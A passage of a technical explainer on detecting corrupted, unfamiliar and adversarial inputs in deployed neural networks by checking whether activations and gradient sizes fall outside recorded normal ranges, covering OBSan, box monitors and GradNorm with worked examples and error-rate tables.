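# Detecting Unwanted and Malicious Inputs by Out-of-Bound Behaviour in Deployed Neural Networks

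## What does it mean for a neural network to go out of bounds?

Out-of-bound behaviour occurs when a neural network computes unusual values while processing an input. A network that labels photographs, for example, computes thousands of intermediate values before it gives an answer. On ordinary photographs, most of these values stay within ranges that the developers can record in advance. Once deployed, the network can compare the values for each new input with these ranges and raise an alarm when too many fall outside. This is meant to catch damaged pictures, pictures of things for which the network has no label, and pictures that an attacker has altered. The term comes from *OBSAN* (Chen, Yuan and Wang, 2023), which presented a security tool of the same name.

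### Activations and gradients

A neural network is a chain of functions called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it and produces a new list. The first list is the input, for instance the brightness of every pixel in an image, and the last holds one score for each possible answer. Each neuron in a layer produces one number in that layer's list. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) describes the simplest design, in which a neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and applies a fixed non-linear function to the sum. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves a sum of 2.3 unchanged and turns a sum of −1.7 into 0. The result is the neuron's activation for that input. Training adjusts the weights using labelled examples. The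 weights then stay fixed, so the activations vary only with the input.

Some neurons respond to features that a person would recognise. In an illustration by Chen and colleagues, a picture of a rooster strongly activates neurons that respond to the colour white and, usually in deeper layers, neurons that respond to a beak or a comb. The normal range of such a neuron runs from zero to the largest activation recorded over many ordinary pictures. If an input produces an activation three times that maximum, the network is computing with a value that none of the recorded pictures produced.

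A gradient measures how much a result would change if the numbers that produced it changed slightly. In training, the software measures how far the network's output is from the correct label, then works backwards through the layers to find how each weight contributed to the error. If the network labels the rooster a hen because it relies too much on the beak, training uses the gradient to make it rely more on the comb. The software can do the same calculation after a trained network makes a prediction, without changing any weights. The size of the resulting gradient also has a normal range. Range checks on activations are forward checks, and those on gradient size are backward checks.

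### Why not just look at the answer?

Most image classifiers finish with the softmax function, which turns the scores x₁, x₂, … of the last layer into positive numbers that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

*Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) points out that a classifier must by definition output one of the classes it was trained for, so a network that reads handwritten digits will label a picture of a boot as a digit. It can also give that digit a high probability, rather than about 0.1 to each of the ten, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. If one score exceeds each of the other nine by 6, its probability is 1/(1 + 9e⁻⁶), or about 0.98, whether or not the picture contains a digit.

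A neural network can assign a high probability to a meaningless input, which is the reason for looking at its hidden layers. Cheng and colleagues trained digit classifiers and gave them 10,000 pictures of clothing. The classifiers labelled around 4,000 of these as a digit with a probability between 0.95 and 1. The experiment used only one pair of datasets, a limitation acknowledged in the tutorial, so the result is little evidence of how often other networks make this error.

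### Four kinds of unwanted input

- A *corrupted input* has damaged content: a portrait in which a patch of random noise has replaced an ear. The file is still valid and every pixel value is legal, so a format check lets it through.
- An *unfamiliar input* is intact but of a kind outside the network's training: a photograph of a fish, given to a network that sorts cats from dogs.
- An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has changed slightly and on purpose so that the network errs: a photograph of a cat, with pixel changes too faint to notice, that comes out as a dog.
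- An input with a *backdoor trigger* carries a pattern that someone secretly trained the model to answer with an output of their choice: a stop sign with a small yellow sticker, which the model labels as a speed limit although it reads every other stop sign correctly.

Chen and colleagues built OBSan to detect corrupted, unfamiliar and adversarial inputs, but did not list backdoors among its targets. Adversarial examples are a form of evasion attack, and backdoors are a form of poisoning attack. NIST, the US standards institute, lists both classes among the most widely studied and effective attacks on machine learning.

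These four definitions class an input as unwanted because of its content, its origin or somebody's intention, whereas out-of-bound behaviour concerns the activations inside the network. Only testing can show how well one indicates the other, and two rates measure this. The false alarm rate is the share of ordinary inputs that set off the alarm, and the miss rate is the share of unwanted inputs that do not. Suppose an operator runs 1,000 ordinary photographs and 200 corrupted ones through a check, and the alarm sounds for 20 of the ordinary and 170 of the corrupted. The false alarm rate is then 2% and the miss rate 15%. A stricter alarm threshold lowers the miss rate but causes more false alarms, so neither figure means much without the other. The miss rate should also be reported with the kind of input tested, since a check that catches nearly all noise-damaged portraits may miss most photographs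 of fish.

### The comparison with software sanitizers

OBSan takes its name and design from sanitizers, which are tools for checking ordinary programs. In the C programming language, a program can reserve space for 100 numbers, at positions 0 to 99, and then try to read position 100. C does not check for this, so the program may read whatever is stored there, which is a well-known source of crashes and security holes. A sanitizer is an addition to the compiler, the software that turns source code into a runnable program, and it inserts checks for such errors during that translation.

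The best known is LLVM's *AddressSanitizer*. It keeps a map of the computer's memory in which one byte describes each group of eight. A zero means the program may use all eight bytes, a number from 1 to 7 means it may use only that many, starting from the first, and a negative number means it may use none of them. The inserted code checks the map before each memory access. On the first forbidden access, it prints an error and stops the program.

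Stopping is reasonable there because the boundary is part of the program's definition. The array has 100 places, so no legitimate use reads a 101st. LLVM's manual states that the tool "does not produce false alarms", except for one optional class of checks on containers, and advises developers who suspect a false alarm to look again.

A neuron's range ends at the most extreme value in the calibration data, the data used to set the ranges, rather than at a limit fixed by definition. An ordinary input can therefore fall outside it. Suppose that n calibration images and one new image all come from the same source. For any given neuron, each of the n + 1 images is equally likely to produce the highest activation, so the new one sets a record with a probability of at most 1/(n + 1). That is tiny for one neuron, but a network has many. With 50,000 calibration images and 26,570 neurons, the number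 in the largest network that Chen and colleagues tested, the expected number of new records per image is up to 26,570/50,001, or about 0.53. That is roughly one for every two ordinary images. OBSan therefore counts the neurons outside their range for each input, called the violation count, and flags an input only when that count passes a threshold.

Ordinary images sometimes push neurons outside their training ranges. *DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu et al., 2018) recorded the range of every neuron in several networks on training data, then ran ordinary test images through them. Each neuron has two out-of-range regions, one above its range and one below. In a digit classifier with 52 neurons, 10,000 test digits together reached 43.3% of these regions. In a photograph classifier with about 94,000 neurons, 5,000 photographs together reached 4.1%. A region counts as reached even if only one image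 reached it, so these percentages are not false alarm rates.

The opposite failure occurs when a harmful input keeps every value within its range. This can happen because separate ranges for each neuron ignore how the neurons vary together. For example, one neuron might respond to fur and another to a beak. In the calibration pictures, cats produce high values in the first neuron and roosters produce high values in the second, but no picture does both. A doctored image that does both is unlike anything in the calibration data, yet each value is within its range. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that when a point lies inside the recorded bounds, nothing follows about whether the input belongs to the class.

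An out-of-bounds violation in a C program is itself a fault, but in a neural network it is only evidence of one, and the strength of that evidence has to be measured. Some of the literature blurs this distinction. In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) stress that when their monitor reports an unseen pattern, the report is always genuine. This is true, and useful to an engineer who has to certify a vehicle, but it guarantees only that the pattern was absent from the training record. The network's answer may still be right. Henzinger and colleagues prove a stronger result, that every rejection is correct once the recorded bounds have "converged", meaning that no further input of a known class could widen them. However, an operator has no obvious way to tell when the bounds have converged, since an input that would widen them may still arrive.

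### From grading tests to guarding programs

Range checks were first used to measure how thoroughly tests exercise a network. Software engineers already measured the share of a program's statements that their tests run, and some standards for space software require 100%. An earlier system, DeepXplore, applied this idea to networks by counting the neurons whose output rose above a single threshold. Ma and colleagues objected that neurons differ widely, so a threshold that one neuron easily exceeds can be too high for another to reach. They instead gave each neuron its own range, taken from the training data. Their neuron boundary coverage is the number of out-of-range regions that a set of tests reaches, divided by twice the number of neurons. Testers want high coverage because errors may occur undetected in rarely visited regions. Its value for testing is disputed. *Neuron Sensitivity Guided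 Test Case Selection for Deep Learning Testing* (2023) found that choosing tests by coverage criteria of this family was neither effective nor efficient. That result does not show whether the same ranges are good for detecting unwanted inputs.

The 2018 monitor by Cheng and colleagues was motivated by concerns about car safety. It records only whether each ReLU let the signal through or set it to zero, so a layer of 40 neurons yields a pattern of 40 ones and zeros. The monitor stores the patterns from correctly classified training images, together with close variants, as the network's "comfort zone" for each class. In their example, the network labels a scooter as a car. The label looks normal, but the pattern matches none that the training cars produced. They also proposed that developers could treat a run of unseen patterns as a sign that the roads had changed and the network needed an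 update.

On/off patterns discard magnitude, so an activation of 0.1 and one of 500 look the same. Boxes keep this information as a list of intervals, one per neuron. The monitor of Henzinger and colleagues draws boxes around the values that each class produced in training. If the values for a new input fall outside every box for the predicted class, the system returns "do not know" instead of the label. According to the later tutorial by Cheng and colleagues, two groups arrived at the idea independently at around the same time. The other group wanted to use boxes in mathematical proofs. Proving that the last few layers never produce a dangerous output is far easier if the values entering them are assumed to lie in a box, and the monitor checks that assumption while the system runs.

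OBSan moved the check into the shipped program. Companies that put networks on phones, small devices or cloud servers increasingly use a compiler, such as the open-source TVM, to turn the network into a standalone executable. Chen and colleagues argue that existing detectors, written for development frameworks such as PyTorch, are hard to adapt to these executables, and they describe OBSan as the first security hardening built into a production compiler of this kind. It is intended for the model's owner, who supplies the calibration data, compiles the network and releases the program with the checks built in. An owner who sells a model for others to compile can share the recorded ranges and keep the training images private. Unlike AddressSanitizer, which LLVM does not intend for production executables, OBSan is meant to run on every input in daily use. When it detects a problem, the program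 keeps running and returns its usual prediction with an alert, partly because developers do not expect a model to throw errors and no standard exists for handling them. Halting would also be hard to justify because going out of bounds is much weaker evidence of a problem in a neural network than in a C program.

All of these methods assume that the calibration data represent ordinary use. Chen and colleagues ask for a dataset "representative of the expected benign inputs" and consider standard training sets good enough. Cheng and colleagues state that the error rates of their 2018 monitor hold provided that the data in operation have the same distribution as the validation data. Benchmarks almost guarantee this because their test and training images come from the same collection. There is no such guarantee for a camera on a road. If its calibration images were all taken in summer, the first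 snowfall may set off alarms on scenes that the network handles well. If the calibration set includes a few damaged frames, they widen the ranges, and similar damage can later pass without an alarm.

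## How are the normal ranges of neurons recorded and checked?

To set the normal ranges, developers run the calibration data through the trained network and record the activations in one or more layers. They keep only a summary of these activations, such as each neuron's minimum and maximum. Some designs keep more detail than others, and an unusual input can pass the check if it differs from normal inputs only in details the summary leaves out.

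### The box monitor

Henzinger and colleagues build their monitor from labelled training images in three steps:

1. Run each image through the network and write down the activations of the watched layer as a vector, a list with one number per neuron. Sort the vectors by class, leaving out images that the network misclassified.
2. Within each class, group the vectors that lie close together.
3. For each group, store the smallest and largest activation of every neuron. With d neurons this gives 2d numbers, which mark the sides of a d-dimensional box.

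At run time, the monitor checks a new vector only against the boxes for the predicted class and accepts the prediction if any of them contains the vector. A vector is outside a box if even one neuron's value is outside its interval.

The grouping uses k-means, which places k centres among the vectors, assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The algorithm needs k in advance, so Henzinger and colleagues raise it step by step. Each time, they add up the squared distances between the vectors and their centres, and they stop when the total falls by less than a set fraction. They used 7% for three of their four datasets. Their traffic-sign dataset had fewer than 1,000 training images per class, too few for the boxes to cover the normal range, so there they used 30% and enlarged every box by 10%.

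Every vector used to build the boxes lies inside one of them by construction, so the monitor never rejects an image used to build it. A test on those images would show no false alarms even if the boxes were poor, so the monitor has to be tested on new images.

### Two neurons, nine inputs

Henzinger and colleagues illustrate the method with a tiny network whose watched layer has two neurons. Four training inputs belong to one class, here called A, and five to another, B. They produce these activations:

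- A: (0.30, 0.45), (0.38, 0.51), (0.40, 0.48), (0.52, 0.48)
- B: (0.02, 0.33), (0.04, 0.30), (0, 0.27), (0, 0.30), (0, 0.39)

With one group per class, the box for A is [0.30, 0.52] by [0.45, 0.51] and the box for B is [0, 0.04] by [0.27, 0.39]. Suppose the network assigns label B to a new input whose vector is (0.10, 0.30). The second activation is within the range for B, but the first is above 0.04, so the monitor rejects the label. It would also reject label B for an input with vector (0.45, 0.47), even though that vector lies inside the box for A.

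The vector (0.04, 0.39) passes, although no training input of class B had such high values for both activations at once and the nearest training vector is 0.04 away. The vector (0.05, 0.30) fails, although it is only 0.01 away from a training vector. Both results follow from giving each neuron a separate range.

Grouping can exclude the corner, but it can also exclude points between training values. The best division of class B into two groups puts (0, 0.39) on its own and the other four vectors together, which cuts the total squared distance from 0.0096 to 0.0029. The larger group's box is then [0, 0.04] by [0.27, 0.33], so the monitor rejects (0.04, 0.39). It also rejects (0, 0.36), which lies midway between two training values and was accepted before. With so few vectors, every further division removes more than half of the remaining total, so the stopping rule would end with five boxes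 of one vector each, and the monitor would reject almost every new input. A real class has hundreds or thousands of vectors, but small groups still carry the same risk.

*Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021) proposed a way to measure the empty space. The method divides each side of the original box into as many equal parts as there are vectors, then calculates the share of the resulting cells that the smaller boxes touch. In the paper's example, five vectors in two dimensions give 25 cells, and the boxes for two groups touch seven of them. A single box would also have accepted the other 72% of the space, which neither group's box touches. The empty share is much larger in a real layer. If a group spans half the original interval for each of 40 neurons, its box fills less than a trillionth of the original.

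Wu and colleagues also draw boxes around the activations that accompanied wrong decisions, which Henzinger and colleagues discard. Their method accepts a vector that lies only in boxes from correct decisions, marks one that lies in both kinds as "uncertain", and rejects anything else. Many uncertain results mean either that the boxes are too large or that the network does not separate right answers from wrong ones in that layer. The method needs enough errors to learn from, but a digit classifier with 99% accuracy on 60,000 training images makes about 600, or about 60 per class.

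### OBSan's forward check

Chen and colleagues' forward check covers the whole network. To build the check, the compiler processes the network twice. In record mode, it produces an auxiliary program that runs the training data and logs each neuron's lowest and highest activation. In detect mode, it compiles the original network again, building in the recorded ranges and adding a comparison to each neuron.

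Both the ranges and T, the threshold for the violation count, come from the training data. The first 90% of the images only set the ranges. The remaining 10% then go through, and whenever one of them pushes any neuron outside its current range, the procedure records that image's violation count and widens the ranges to include it. If a is the smallest count recorded and b the largest, then

T = (1 − m)a + mb

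where m is a number between 0 and 1 that the owner chooses. Chen and colleagues write it as μ and use 0.3 in their experiments. With a = 1 and b = 201, T is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 201 = 61, so an input with 61 violations passes and one with 62 sets off the alarm. Setting m to 0 would lower T to 1 and cause many false alarms, while setting it to 1 would raise T to 201 and miss more unwanted inputs.

This rule makes the threshold depend heavily on a single image. The record excludes images without violations, so a is at least 1, and with thousands of images it will rarely be much more. T is then about three tenths of the highest count. If one badly damaged photograph among the last 5,000 pushed 2,001 neurons out of range, T would rise from 61 to 601, and the photograph would also widen 2,001 ranges. A percentile of the recorded counts would be less sensitive to one bad image.

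The network was also trained on the last 10% of the images. Its activations on new photographs may stray further from the normal ranges, so the recorded counts may be lower than those ordinary inputs produce in use. Images set aside before training would give a fairer threshold.

#### One range per neuron, or one per class?

The published description of OBSan is inconsistent about whether its ranges depend on the class. Like Henzinger and colleagues, Chen and colleagues define a violation relative to the range for a given class. But they describe the run-time test as comparing each neuron with a single range, without mentioning the predicted class, and their diagram of a small protected network shows one stored reference per layer.

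Whether ranges are recorded for each class or for all classes together affects what the check can catch. In the two-neuron example, the ranges over both classes together are [0, 0.52] and [0.27, 0.51]. The vector (0.10, 0.30), which is outside the ranges for B, passes this check, as does anything in the wide gap between the two classes. Ranges for each class are stricter but harder to apply, because the predicted class is not available until the last layer has finished. The program would have to keep a separate violation count for every class and then use the count for the predicted class.

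Other evidence is mixed on whether the forward check gives each neuron one range for all classes or a separate range for each class. In the instructions for their released code, Chen and colleagues label the check "NBC", probably short for neuron boundary coverage, a measure by Ma and colleagues that uses one range for all classes. The file sizes suggest separate ranges. The check added 2.6 MB to the program for ResNet50, the photograph classifier with 26,570 neurons. At four bytes per number, one range per neuron needs about 0.2 MB, and ten ranges per neuron, one for each class, need about 2.1 MB. The added code also takes up space, so the file sizes are not conclusive. Anyone who rebuilds the check should try both versions, because the reported error rates may hold for only one of them.

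#### What counts as a neuron

ResNet50 is a convolutional network, so most of its layers slide small sets of weights across the image. Each set produces a grid of values, called a channel, with one value per position. The 26,560 channels in the convolutional layers and the network's 10 outputs add up to exactly the 26,570 neurons that Chen and colleagues count. One range therefore covers an entire channel, and the program must combine the channel's values before or during the comparison. Averaging them would dilute the effect of a small defect, such as a patch of noise in one corner, while taking the maximum would not.

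In the diagram of the small network, the check reads the sums that a layer produces before ReLU and skips ReLU's output. Chen and colleagues present this as a way to save work, but it also preserves information. ReLU turns both −1.7 and −170 into 0, whereas a check placed before it can detect that −170 is far below anything in the calibration data.

### Other summaries of normal activations

A box is one of several ways to summarize the vectors. The table shows other summaries of the five class B vectors and the result each gives for two new vectors: (0.05, 0.30), which is just outside the box but very close to a training vector, and (0.04, 0.39), which is in the empty corner.

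| Summary | Stored for d neurons | (0.05, 0.30) | (0.04, 0.39) | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-off patterns | Sets of d ones and zeros | Passes | Passes | Size of activations |
| One box | 2d numbers | Fails | Passes | How neurons vary together |
| Box enlarged by 50% | 2d numbers | Passes | Passes | How neurons vary together |
| Two boxes from k-means | 4d numbers | Fails | Fails | Empty space within each box |
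| Smallest ball | d + 1 numbers | Passes | Fails | Differences in scale between neurons |
| Octagon | Up to 2d² numbers | Fails | Fails | Patterns among three or more neurons |
| Mean ± 2 standard deviations | 2d numbers | Fails | Passes | How neurons vary together |

#### On-off patterns

Cheng and colleagues adjust how strict their on-off monitor is using the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two patterns differ. At distance 0, the monitor accepts only the patterns stored from training. At distance 1, it also accepts patterns that differ from a stored one at a single neuron, so if 001 is stored, it also accepts 101, 011 and 000. In a layer of 40 neurons, each stored pattern has 40 neighbours at distance 1 and another 780 at distance 2.

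On handwritten digits, 7.66% of the validation images had an unseen pattern at distance 0, 2.01% at distance 1 and 0.6% at distance 2. Of the images flagged for an unseen pattern, the network had misclassified 10.7% at distance 0 and 31.7% at distance 2. Cheng and colleagues use this rise to decide how far to enlarge the set. But the warnings also missed more of the network's errors as the distance grew. The network misclassified 1.19% of all the images, so the warnings covered about 69% of its errors at distance 0 and only about 16% at distance 2.

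The monitor stores the patterns in a binary decision diagram, a branching chart that tests one neuron after another and merges branches that continue in the same way. A lookup takes at most one step per neuron, regardless of how many patterns the diagram holds. Building the diagram is harder, and Cheng and colleagues put the practical limit at around 200 neurons. Henzinger and colleagues ran out of memory on a layer of 84 neurons, using a machine with 8 GB. For wide layers, Cheng and colleagues suggest monitoring only the neurons that most influence the score of the class in question. In the last hidden layer, that influence is usually the weight that connects the neuron to the score. Their stop-sign monitor covered a quarter of the 84 neurons in its layer.

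#### Enlarged boxes

Enlarging a box serves the same purpose as raising the Hamming distance. In the example, the interval for the first neuron of class B is centred at 0.02 and extends 0.02 to either side. To include 0.05, it must extend 0.03, an enlargement of 50%. Henzinger and colleagues calculate the enlargement factor needed for every rejected input, so a developer can choose an enlargement by the false alarm rate it would produce. For a classifier trained on five of the ten digits, a factor of 0.09 was enough to remove every false alarm. They calculated that factor from the test images themselves, so new images might need a larger one.

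Enlarging an interval by a percentage has no effect if its width is zero. Wu and colleagues note that boxes around groups often have zero width for some neurons. For example, a ReLU neuron that stayed off for every image in a group has the range [0, 0], and an activation of 0.001 violates it whatever the percentage. Adding a fixed margin solves this, but a margin that suits a neuron that usually reaches 0.04 is negligible for one that reaches 40.

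#### Balls and octagons

A ball has the same radius in every direction. The smallest ball around the vectors of class B has its centre at (0, 0.33) and a radius of 0.06, because the second neuron varies over a range of 0.12. The ball therefore includes values of the first neuron up to 0.06, which is 50% above its recorded maximum. Henzinger and colleagues found balls too coarse because neurons in a real layer differ widely in scale.

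An octagon is a box with additional limits on the sum and the difference of each pair of neurons. In class B the two activations never add up to more than 0.39, so the octagon excludes (0.04, 0.39), where they add up to 0.43. An octagon needs up to 3,200 limits for a layer of 40 neurons, compared with 80 for a box. On handwritten digits, boxes on four layers detected more unfamiliar inputs than octagons on one layer, with fewer false alarms and in a fraction of the time. This suggests that monitoring more layers is a better use of computing power than describing one layer in more detail. It does not show that boxes describe a given layer better, because the comparison changed both the shape and the number of layers.

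#### Means, deviations and percentiles

A neuron's range can be based on the mean and the standard deviation, which measures the typical distance from the mean. Both draw on all the images, whereas a minimum and a maximum each come from one extreme image. Hashemi and colleagues built a monitor this way in 2021, treating each neuron's activations as roughly bell-shaped. For the first neuron of class B, the mean is 0.012 and the standard deviation is 0.016, so a range of two standard deviations either side of the mean runs from −0.020 to 0.044. The lower limit is useless because ReLU never produces a negative number. Many neurons are off for most inputs and occasionally very active, so a symmetrical range often fits them poorly.

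These ranges also exclude some ordinary values on purpose. In a bell curve, about 4.6% of values lie more than two standard deviations from the mean, so a network with 26,570 neurons would average over 1,200 violations per ordinary image, and the threshold would have to be higher than that. Percentile ranges also exclude some ordinary values, but they don't assume a bell curve. If each range runs from the 1st to the 99th percentile, 2% of the calibration values lie outside it, or about 530 neurons per image on average. Excluding these values keeps a single odd image in the calibration data from moving the limits much. Chen and colleagues use percentiles for the gradient ranges in their backward check, but they use the full minimum and maximum in their forward check.

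### Which layers to watch

Cheng et al. and Henzinger et al. both monitor layers near the output. They assume activations there are similar for inputs of the same class and different for inputs of different classes. Earlier layers respond to simpler features that many classes share, such as the colour white, so the ranges for, say, roosters and cats overlap more.

A confidence threshold is also a range check, applied to the output layer. Henzinger and colleagues point out that rejecting predictions below a confidence of 0.9, for example, amounts to a box on that layer, in which the probability of the predicted class must lie between 0.9 and 1 and the other probabilities can take any value. This check has only one interval and does not cover the hidden layers.

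A developer can monitor several layers by joining their activations into one long vector or by giving each layer its own monitor. A joined vector preserves relations between layers, but k-means works less well as the number of dimensions grows. Henzinger and colleagues therefore use separate monitors and accept an input only if all of them do. They tested every combination of the last three hidden layers of a digit classifier. The last hidden layer was enough by itself when the network had learned most of the ten digits, but when it had learned only a few, combining layers detected more unfamiliar digits than any single layer. This is probably because a network trained only to tell 0 from 1 needs few features near its output, so a 7 may look much like a 1 there.

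Chen and colleagues started with every layer and then removed checks to save time. They ranked the layers by the average of their squared weights and removed the checks from the lowest-ranked layers first. The results for ResNet50 show how much the choice of layers matters:

| Layers without checks | Neurons still checked | False alarm rate | Miss rate, corrupted inputs | Miss rate, adversarial examples |
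|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26,570 | 1.11% | 10.57% | 2.35% |
| 20% | 18,890 | 1.25% | 1.90% | 0.82% |
| 40% | 9,418 | 0.27% | 0.03% | 28.21% |
| 60% | 4,554 | 0.30% | 0.00% | 99.42% |
| 80% | 1,546 | 0.07% | 0.00% | 100.00% |
| All but the output layer | 10 | 0.42% | 99.11% | 22.84% |

Chen and colleagues recommend removing the checks from a fifth of the layers, which improved detection of both corrupted images and adversarial examples. Some neurons evidently added more noise than information to the violation count. Removing checks from more layers lowered the miss rate for corrupted images but raised it for adversarial examples. With four fifths of the layers unchecked, the program caught every corrupted image and missed every adversarial example.

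The remaining checks were probably in early layers. After the 80% cut, about 11 layers were left with some 140 neurons each, whereas the average layer has nearly 500, and ResNet50's layers become wider towards the output. This would fit the inputs, because a patch of random noise differs from a natural image in its simplest features, which early layers measure, while an adversarial change is too faint to disturb those layers much and has its effect in later ones. The false alarm rate also fell, from 1.11% to 0.07%, so a more lenient threshold may explain part of the loss, but not all of it, since the checks still caught every corrupted image at the same threshold.

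Ranking layers by the size of their weights is a crude way to choose which ones to monitor. The ranking comes from methods for shrinking networks, where small weights suggest that a layer contributes little to the answer. It uses no data about unwanted inputs, and a layer that matters little for ordinary predictions may still reveal an attack. Testing the layers on examples of unwanted inputs would be more direct, but the chosen layers might then work only for those examples.

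Adding the violations of all layers into one count also gives wide layers more influence. With a threshold of 61, all ten output neurons could leave their ranges without setting off the alarm, even though checks on those ten alone caught 77% of the adversarial examples. Henzinger and colleagues avoid this by monitoring layers separately, so that any one layer can reject an input. Giving each layer its own count and threshold would keep that advantage and still tolerate a few out-of-range neurons, as OBSan does, but the owner would have to set 54 thresholds for ResNet50 instead of one.

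## What do out-of-range gradients reveal that activations do not?

OBSan's forward check compares each neuron's activation with that neuron's normal range. Its backward check reduces a layer to one number, the size of a gradient, and compares that number with a normal range. The backward check can therefore react when many neurons have fairly high activations at once, even if none of them is outside its own range. The idea of using gradient size comes from *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (Huang, Geng and Li, 2021), which proposed GradNorm, a detector of unfamiliar images.

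### From prediction to alarm

A deployed network has no correct label to compare its output with, so the backward check uses a fixed reference instead: the uniform distribution u, which gives each of the C classes a probability of 1/C. For every input, the program takes four steps:

1. It runs the network and takes the output probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_C.
2. It measures how far they are from uniform, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence D = Σₖ (1/C) log((1/C)/pₖ).
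3. It calculates the gradient of D over the weights in the checked layers.
4. It reduces the gradient to a single length and raises an alarm if that length is outside the normal range.

D is zero when all classes are equally probable and grows as the network becomes more confident. With ten classes, D is 0.55 when the top class has a probability of 0.6 and 3.2 when it has 0.98, if the other nine classes share the rest evenly.

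Chen and colleagues set the range by running a tenth of the training images through the network and taking the 1st and 99.5th percentiles of the lengths as its limits. If that tenth is 5,000 images, about 50 fall below the range and 25 above it. The owner can change both percentiles.

A norm measures the length of a list of numbers. The L2 norm, which is length in the everyday sense, is the square root of the sum of the squares. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values, and the L∞ norm is the largest absolute value. OBSan uses L2 by default.

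### Confidence times feature size

For the last layer, a short calculation shows what the check measures. The activations that enter this layer form the feature vector h. The layer gives each class k a score zₖ = Σⱼ Wₖⱼhⱼ + bₖ, where the W are its weights and the b are constants. Substituting the softmax formula for pₖ into the divergence gives

D = log Σᵢ exp(zᵢ) − (1/C) Σₖ zₖ − log C

The derivative of the first term with respect to zₖ is pₖ, and that of the second is −1/C, so

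∂D/∂zₖ = pₖ − 1/C

A weight Wₖⱼ affects D only through zₖ, which changes by hⱼ for each unit of change in the weight. Therefore

∂D/∂Wₖⱼ = (pₖ − 1/C) hⱼ

Each entry of the gradient is a term that depends on the class times a term that depends on the feature, so the L2 length is also a product:

‖∂D/∂W‖₂ = ‖p − u‖₂ × ‖h‖₂

The first factor measures confidence. With ten classes, it is 0.949 at full confidence, 0.527 when the top class has probability 0.6 and the other nine split the remainder evenly, and 0 when all classes are equally likely. The second factor measures the overall size of the features. The table shows how the two factors combine in five invented cases, assuming a normal range from 9 to 14 and the same even split among the other nine classes.

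| Input | Top probability | Feature length | Gradient length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photograph | 0.99 | 12 | 11.3 | Passes |
| Unfamiliar, network unsure | 0.60 | 12 | 6.3 | Alarm |
| Unfamiliar, network confident | 0.99 | 12 | 11.3 | Passes |
| Altered, large features, network confident | 0.99 | 20 | 18.8 | Alarm |
| Altered, large features, network unsure | 0.60 | 20 | 10.5 | Passes |

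A confident prediction for an unfamiliar image passes the gradient check if the features are of ordinary size. This gap is serious because overconfidence on unfamiliar images was a reason for looking beyond the output. In the last row, both factors are unusual but cancel out. Separate ranges for confidence and feature size would catch that case.

Gradient lengths above and below the range also have different causes. If ordinary images already receive probabilities near 1, the first factor can hardly grow, so a length above the range must come from unusually large features. A length below it can come from low confidence, small features or both. GradNorm has only a lower limit because Huang and colleagues expect unfamiliar images to produce shorter gradients than ordinary ones. OBSan's upper limit can also catch an attack that inflates the features while keeping the network confident.

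### One length or many ranges?

Both factors of the last layer's gradient are available as soon as the network has made its prediction, so the gradient contains no information that the activations lack. A program could calculate its length without a backward pass. The gradient check differs from the forward check only in how it combines the activations.

ResNet50 has 2,048 features entering its last layer. Suppose each has a normal range from 0 to 2, and a typical photograph sets 200 of them to 1 and the rest to 0. The length of the feature vector is then √200, about 14.1. If an altered image sets all 2,048 features to 1, the length rises to 45.3, although every feature is still within its range. The forward check would find no violations in this layer, but the backward check would probably flag the image.

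Conversely, if one of the 200 active features rises to 6, three times its maximum, the length only increases to 15.3, which may well be normal. The length also doesn't depend on which features are active. An image that sets a different 200 features to 1 has the same feature length as the typical photograph, even if no ordinary image combines those features.

This makes the usual explanation for why the check works harder to accept. Chen and colleagues argue that gradients reflect the network's "decision logic" and that an unfamiliar image changes this logic. But if the network switched from relying on a beak to relying on a comb, the last layer's gradient length would stay the same as long as confidence and feature size did. Gradients in earlier layers fit the explanation better because they also depend on the weights and active neurons between those layers and the output.

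### GradNorm on unfamiliar images

GradNorm uses the L1 norm, for which the gradient length is again the product of an output term and a feature term. Huang and colleagues tested whether this product detects more unfamiliar images than either term alone. They used a network trained to recognise 1,000 classes of photographs and four collections of unfamiliar images: one of plants and animals, two of scenes and one of textures. For each method, they set the threshold so that 5% of ordinary images would be flagged, then measured the share of unfamiliar images that were not flagged.

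| Quantity checked | Average miss rate |
|---|---|
| Highest output probability | 77.0% |
| Output term alone | 73.2% |
| Feature term alone | 71.0% |
| Energy score, the best earlier method tested | 71.0% |
| Product of both terms (GradNorm) | 54.7% |

The energy score is calculated from the class scores before softmax. The product did clearly better than either of its terms, so they evidently did not cancel out often enough to outweigh the benefit. GradNorm still missed more than half of the unfamiliar images. It also did worse on wider networks, as tripling the width at the same depth raised the miss rate from about 56% to 66%.

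The uniform reference matters too. A program could instead compute the gradient as in training, with the predicted class standing in for the correct label. The gradient's output term would then shrink towards zero as the network became more confident, and multiplying the features by almost zero would hide their size. With the uniform reference, a confident prediction leaves the feature term nearly intact. When Huang and colleagues tried the predicted class, the miss rate on one collection of scenes rose by 48 percentage points to about 95%, the same as for an alarm that goes off at random for 5% of all images.

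They also found that the gradient length worked better than the divergence D. The formula suggests two reasons. D contains no feature term, and it keeps growing as the probabilities of the improbable classes approach zero. For example, raising the top probability from 0.98 to 0.9999 increases D from 3.2 to 8.0 but the L2 confidence factor only from 0.928 to 0.949. Small differences between near-certain predictions can therefore dominate D.

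### Gradients over weights or over layer outputs?

The published description of OBSan is inconsistent about which gradient it uses. Chen and colleagues introduce the check using gradients with respect to the weights, but their formal definition of a backward violation uses gradients with respect to the layers' outputs. For the last layer, the second version would be p − u, which measures only confidence and, with ten classes, has an L2 length of at most 0.949.

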